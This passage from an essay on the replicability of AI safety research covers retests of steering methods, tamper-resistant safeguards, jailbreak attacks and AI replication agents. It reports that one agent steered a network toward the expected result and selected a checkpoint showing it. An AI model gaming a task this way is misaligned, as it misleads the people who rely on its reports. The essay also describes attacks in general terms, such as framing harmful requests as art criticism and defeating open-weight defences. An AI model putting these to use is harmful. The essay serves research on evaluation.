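| SCORE | 49% of papers | About 40% (median correlation of 0.10 against 0.25) |

SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect, but a study with that power has only about a 45% chance of a significant result if the true effect is 40% of the original size. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed real but small effects. Some shrinkage in effect sizes was also inevitable because the project repeated only positive results. The Center for Open Science says that when other researchers reanalysed the original data, their effect sizes varied but most reached the same qualitative conclusion.

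The reasons for expecting effects to shrink on replication also apply to language models, but the percentages don't. Some safety interventions have much larger effects than a typical psychology experiment, and researchers can collect thousands of responses in an afternoon. On the other hand, a defence has to withstand people trying to defeat it, which is true of few psychological findings.

Exact replication can also be impossible. The SCORE researchers give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replicator today could use Obama again or the current president, depending on what the original claim was about. The same problem arises when a developer withdraws the model that a safety study tested. If the intervention fails on the model's successor, the original result may still have been correct.

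### Retests of safety interventions

Steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs instead of retraining it. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three steering methods on up to 36 models. One of them, DoLa, is meant to make a model more factual by contrasting the predictions of its final layer with those of an earlier layer. The original paper had tested DoLa only on the Llama 1 family. The next table shows scores without and with DoLa on two tests of factual accuracy.

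| Model | TruthfulQA (scale from 0 to 1) | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, original paper | 0.41 to 0.64 | 58% to 62% |
| Llama 7B, retest | 0.41 to 0.52 | 58% to 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 to 0.44 | 72% to 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 to 0.48 | 76% to 76% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 to 0.52 | 51% to 48% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 to 0.46 | 82% to 82% |

The first two rows differ because of a calculation error. The original analysis treated DoLa's raw scores as log-probabilities, which can raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. Correcting this removed about half of the gain on TruthfulQA, but the remaining gain was substantial, and the gain on FACTOR remained.

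The other rows show that DoLa rarely helps other models, which is a different problem. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Da Silva and colleagues reported the best settings they found for each model, which favours DoLa. The retest can't show whether the original team chose Llama 1 because of its results or because many researchers used it.

The effect of steering can also depend on the dataset. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering had the intended effect on average but shifted 29% to 43% of individual samples in the wrong direction. On the six datasets where steering worked worst, it shifted about half of the samples in the wrong direction. A replication could therefore find a clear benefit or none, depending on which dataset it used.

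Safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have a mixed record. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and tested it with at least 24 fine-tuning attacks in each of three subject areas. TAR withstood a wide range of these attacks but resisted some kinds of fine-tuning less well. The paper didn't claim that TAR stopped jailbreaks.

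Two years later, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two attacks that need no fine-tuning, which succeeded against TAR between 9% and 62% of the time, depending on the attack and the prompts. TAR still did better than the unprotected model and another defence, SEAM. The original claim was about fine-tuning, so these results don't contradict it, but a developer who took it to mean protection against tampering in general would have been wrong. The same distinction applies to the adaptive attacks that broke most of 12 published defences.

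*TamperBench* (2026) challenges the original claims more directly. It ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and found current defences of this kind largely unsuccessful. The paper describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because studies differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their metrics.

A safety instruction can also lose its effect between a pilot and the main study. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) used a prefix meant to make simulated agents use more protective language. In the pilot, the ratio of protective language with the prefix to protective language without it met the criterion of being above 1.2. In the main experiment, which used GPT and Qwen models in Japanese and English, the four ratios were 0.74, 0.99, 1.00 and 1.17. The prefix seemed to change the agents' behaviour in another way, so it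 may have worked differently on these models.

The effects of attacks can also replicate in direction but shrink in size. *ASCII Attack* (2026) describes an attack that presents harmful requests as art criticism. This framing raised attack success by 20.1 percentage points in the main dataset, but by only 13.7 points in a second dataset generated by the same team. The effect was still positive under every judge and had the same pattern across topics. The second dataset has more than 42,000 records, so randomness in individual responses is unlikely to explain the difference. Most of the difference came from one model and from responses that only a single judge had counted as successes.

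A replication can also fall short because of the replicator's own mistakes. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt published attacks as working code. The six attacks with the largest shortfalls had success rates averaging 16.2 percentage points below the reported ones. More careful implementation reduced the average gap to 7.6 points and improved five of the six attacks. Part of the improvement could be chance, since the six were chosen for having the largest gaps. Still, small mismatches in prompts or retry rules can weaken an attack. In a test of a defence, the same mistakes would make the defence appear to replicate only because the attack was broken.

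### Which results get retested

These cases can't show how often the effects of safety interventions fail to replicate, because researchers often retest results they already doubt. Suppose that 60 of 200 published interventions have badly overstated effects. If researchers retest 60% of those and 10% of the others, they will run 50 retests, and 36 will fail. The failure rate among retests would be 72%, although only 30% of the published results are badly overstated. Publication can add to this bias, since a paper that breaks a well-known defence attracts more attention than one that confirms it. If researchers mainly retest famous results with good public code, the failure rate among retests may be lower than the rate across all published results.

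A random sample would avoid the problem, but no project appears to have drawn published safety interventions at random and repeated the experiments. The closest is a study registered by Navaie (2026) in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which will record what a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers report, without repeating their experiments. In a pilot of ten papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim (interval 0% to 28%). This is a harsh measure, because a paper announcing a new result can rarely cite a replication of it. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone.

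Thirty replications would give only a rough estimate of the field's failure rate. If 15 failed, the 95% interval would run from 33% to 67%. Even if papers are selected at random, the ones that get replicated may not be a random sample. SCORE had 1,500 eligible papers, but researchers started replications of only 198 and completed 164, depending on resources and who was available. In AI safety, studies of expensive training methods and withdrawn models would probably be the first left out.

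### Replication by AI agents

AI agents could make replication much cheaper. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday on 242 tasks and tested it on another 68, drawn from 100 well-known papers in machine learning and AI for science. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has one hour and one-seventh of a GPU to recreate the figure, often by running a smaller version of the experiment. An automated judge scores the attempt.

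Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. These percentages compare agents and don't measure the share of papers that replicated. Falck and colleagues say that Faraday failed on several results they trust, and that its failures don't imply fundamental problems with the original research. The time limit, the small GPU and details missing from the papers could all cause a failure. Every agent did worse on more recent papers, and papers on language models were among the hardest, which is a bad sign for using such agents on current safety research.

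The judge is another weak point. Its rankings of attempts correlated at 0.19 with those of human experts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The experts didn't agree much with one another either (0.30). This comparison used tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed strongly, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be better. Four of the original researchers also reviewed Faraday's work. They praised parts of the implementation but found unnecessarily convoluted code and a test problem that was "probably too easy".

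False successes may be harder to notice than failures. In one task, the GPT-5.5 agent pushed a network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a saved version that showed it. This selection within the replication was possible because the agent had access to the paper's result. Faraday trained the network properly in the same task. But the judge's score partly depends on how closely the new figure matches the original and how well it supports the paper's claim. An agent that honestly found a famous result to be false could lose marks on both, although it could still score well for integrity and sound experiments.

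Replications by several AI agents aren't necessarily independent. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared weights, training data and training methods may make the errors of AI agents doing research more correlated than those of human researchers. When three replicators each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they are copies that make identical mistakes.

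### Who has a reason to replicate

Navaie proposes that every major safety claim should have at least one independent, hostile replication, in which the replicators assume the result is wrong and try to prove it. Navaie also recommends bounties and career credit for finding flaws. Researchers who can't publish everything for safety or confidentiality reasons would list what they withheld, explain why and describe how outsiders could get access.

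The case for adversarial replication, in which researchers try to break the original result, is strongest for defences. Researchers who built a defence have little reason to spend months breaking it, but real attackers do. A replication that only repeats the original attacks would probably confirm even a defence that fails as soon as someone changes the attack.

A hostile replicator can also overstate results. Suppose that 20 attacks each succeed 10% of the time against a defence, and the replicator tries each one on 100 separate requests. The best attack will appear to succeed about 16% of the time. The replicator should run that attack again on new requests before reporting its success rate. A bounty that pays only for broken defences would discourage people from publishing careful confirmations. Paying for any completed replication, whatever its result, would avoid this, and registered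 reports could guarantee its publication.

Cost is a poor reason not to replicate simple interventions. If the intervention is only a system prompt and both arms use the same prompts, repeating the running example with 80% power takes about 680 responses. Safety training is harder to check because a replication needs several training runs per arm, which few outside groups can afford for a large model. If the original team released the trained models from all its runs, others would need to pay only for new prompts and attacks.
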